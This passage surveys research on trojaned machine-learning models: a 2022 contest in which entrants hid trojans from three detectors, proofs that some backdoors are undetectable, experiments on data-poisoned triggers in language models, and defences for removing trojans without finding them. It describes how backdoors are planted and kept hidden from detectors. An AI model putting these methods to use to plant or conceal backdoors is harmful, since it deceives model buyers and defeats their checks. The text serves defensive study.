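In another track of the 2022 challenge, contestants tried to hide trojans from detectors. They had to submit 200 trojaned digit classifiers whose triggers worked more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on each entry and scored it by the highest ROC-AUC any of them achieved, so lower scores were better.

| Trojaned networks | Highest ROC-AUC of the three detectors |
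|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 0.941 |
| The organisers' own evasive trojans | 0.739 |
| Third-best entry | 0.542 |
| Second-best entry | 0.526 |
| Best entry | 0.493 |

The scores make the trojans look slightly better hidden than they were. For two of the detectors, contestants could lower their scores by pushing the ROC-AUC below 0.5, but a defender could then do better than chance by reversing the detector's answers. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winners' trojans were still harder to detect than the organisers' after allowing for this. The third detector, MNTD, did no better than chance even though the organisers had trained it on examples of each contestant's trojans.

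Other detectors may still detect trojans that evade these three. In the challenge's final round, two teams perfectly detected the trojans produced by the second-best entry's method. This is little reassurance to a buyer, because the attacker may know which detectors are in use and the buyer does not know which new one would work.

### When no practical test can find the trojan

The contest did not settle whether a better detector always exists. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are settings where none does.

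In their definition, a tester receives either an honestly trained model or a trojaned one and has to say which it is. The trojan is undetectable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which is meant to exclude tests that would take impractically long.

They proved separate results for testers with different access:

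| | Tester can only run the model | Tester also has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | two simple kinds of network that use random features |
| What the attacker controls | the finished model | the random numbers used in training |
| Main assumption | secure digital signatures exist | certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve |
| What the tester cannot do | find a single input on which the original and trojaned models differ | tell the trojaned model from an honest one, even with the training data |

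A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Secure websites depend on such signatures, so most people already rely on the assumption in the first column. The result rules out every detector that works only from a model's answers, at least against an attacker this capable, but it doesn't protect the attacker from a tester who examines the model's weights.

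The result for testers with the weights is stronger, but it covers only simple networks. If an efficient test existed, someone could use it to solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible, such as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could hide a trojan this well with other popular training methods, so the result does not show that trojans in today's large language models can be undetectable to someone with the weights.

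### Why poisoned data is a different case

In both results, the attacker is the supplier, who either edits the finished model or chooses the random numbers used to train it. Someone who posts poisoned pictures on the web can do neither. The developer runs a training program the attacker hasn't tampered with, so the model has to learn the trojan from the poisoned data.

The 2022 paper draws this distinction. It remarks that strategies based on data poisoning "likely fail to be undetectable", citing Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures. But spectral signatures failed to detect Saha and colleagues' hidden triggers, and nobody has proved that every trojan from poisoned data is detectable.

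Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of the poisoned data. The attacker uses these labels to teach the model a rule for which inputs count as triggers. If the model learns the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training program and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from labelled examples, the attacker's own training will fail. The attacker therefore cannot plant a working rule that nobody else could learn.

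Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position in a list of 16. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples, but both they and the defenders' models did no better than chance on new ones.

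This result is of limited use before deployment because the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A buyer who does not know whether a model contains a trojan has no such examples. Kaneko says that recovering the rule is a different problem from detecting a trojan.

In another experiment, Kaneko used the trigger-inversion method PICCOLO to help find examples, then labelled them by the model's responses. The trojan activated only when all its trigger strings appeared together. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also used the response the trojan was meant to produce, which a buyer usually would not know.

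The proof also does not cover attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, including clean-label attacks like that of Saha and colleagues.

### Removing a trojan without finding it

A buyer may be able to disable a trojan that no test can detect. The 2022 paper considers three ways to do this, each with a serious limit.

One option is to make the supplier prove that it followed an agreed training program, using random numbers that the buyer provides or can verify. This suits a buyer who only needs someone else's computers. It works less well when the supplier also designs the training, because there is no agreed program to check. The proof also takes the supplier much more work than the training alone.

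The buyer could instead train the model a little further, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make the trojans covered by their first result survive this. They leave open whether an attacker can do the same for those covered by their second.

The third option is to add random noise to every input, so that an attacker's small changes lose their effect. The buyer needs to know roughly how large those changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise the buyer will add can use a larger change, and adding enough noise to counter it may make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

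*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, similar to handwashing, in which soap removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. The paper's example is a program that adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number such as 20, asks the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, and then asks it to add the two answers. The result is still 82, but the program never receives the original question.

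Each run uses the faulty program three times, so at least one answer is wrong in about 39% of runs. If the user repeats the calculation 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1%. The user does not need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

Related methods provably work for some machine-learning tasks. They replace the input that the attacker may have chosen with several random ones, on which the model is probably accurate, and use the model's outputs to work out the answer for the original input. Because they need only those outputs, hiding the trojan in the weights does not help the attacker.

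But this works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. In addition, for example, one sum can be worked out from other sums. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. No such pattern is known for recognising stop signs or answering questions in English. The method guarantees that its answer to each input would be essentially the same whether or not the model had a trojan, but it does not guarantee that every answer is right. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

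Other theoretical results are mixed. Christiano and co-workers studied an attacker who chooses the trojaned function directly and a defender who must recognise the trigger when it arrives. According to Kaneko, they proved that the defender can succeed efficiently if the functions come from an efficiently learnable class. They also proved, under a strong cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence exists for a much broader class. Draguns and co-workers wrote trojans directly into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They claim that even a defender with the weights cannot feasibly activate such a trojan. That attack requires control of the model file, so it is a reason to worry about the supplier rather than public training data.
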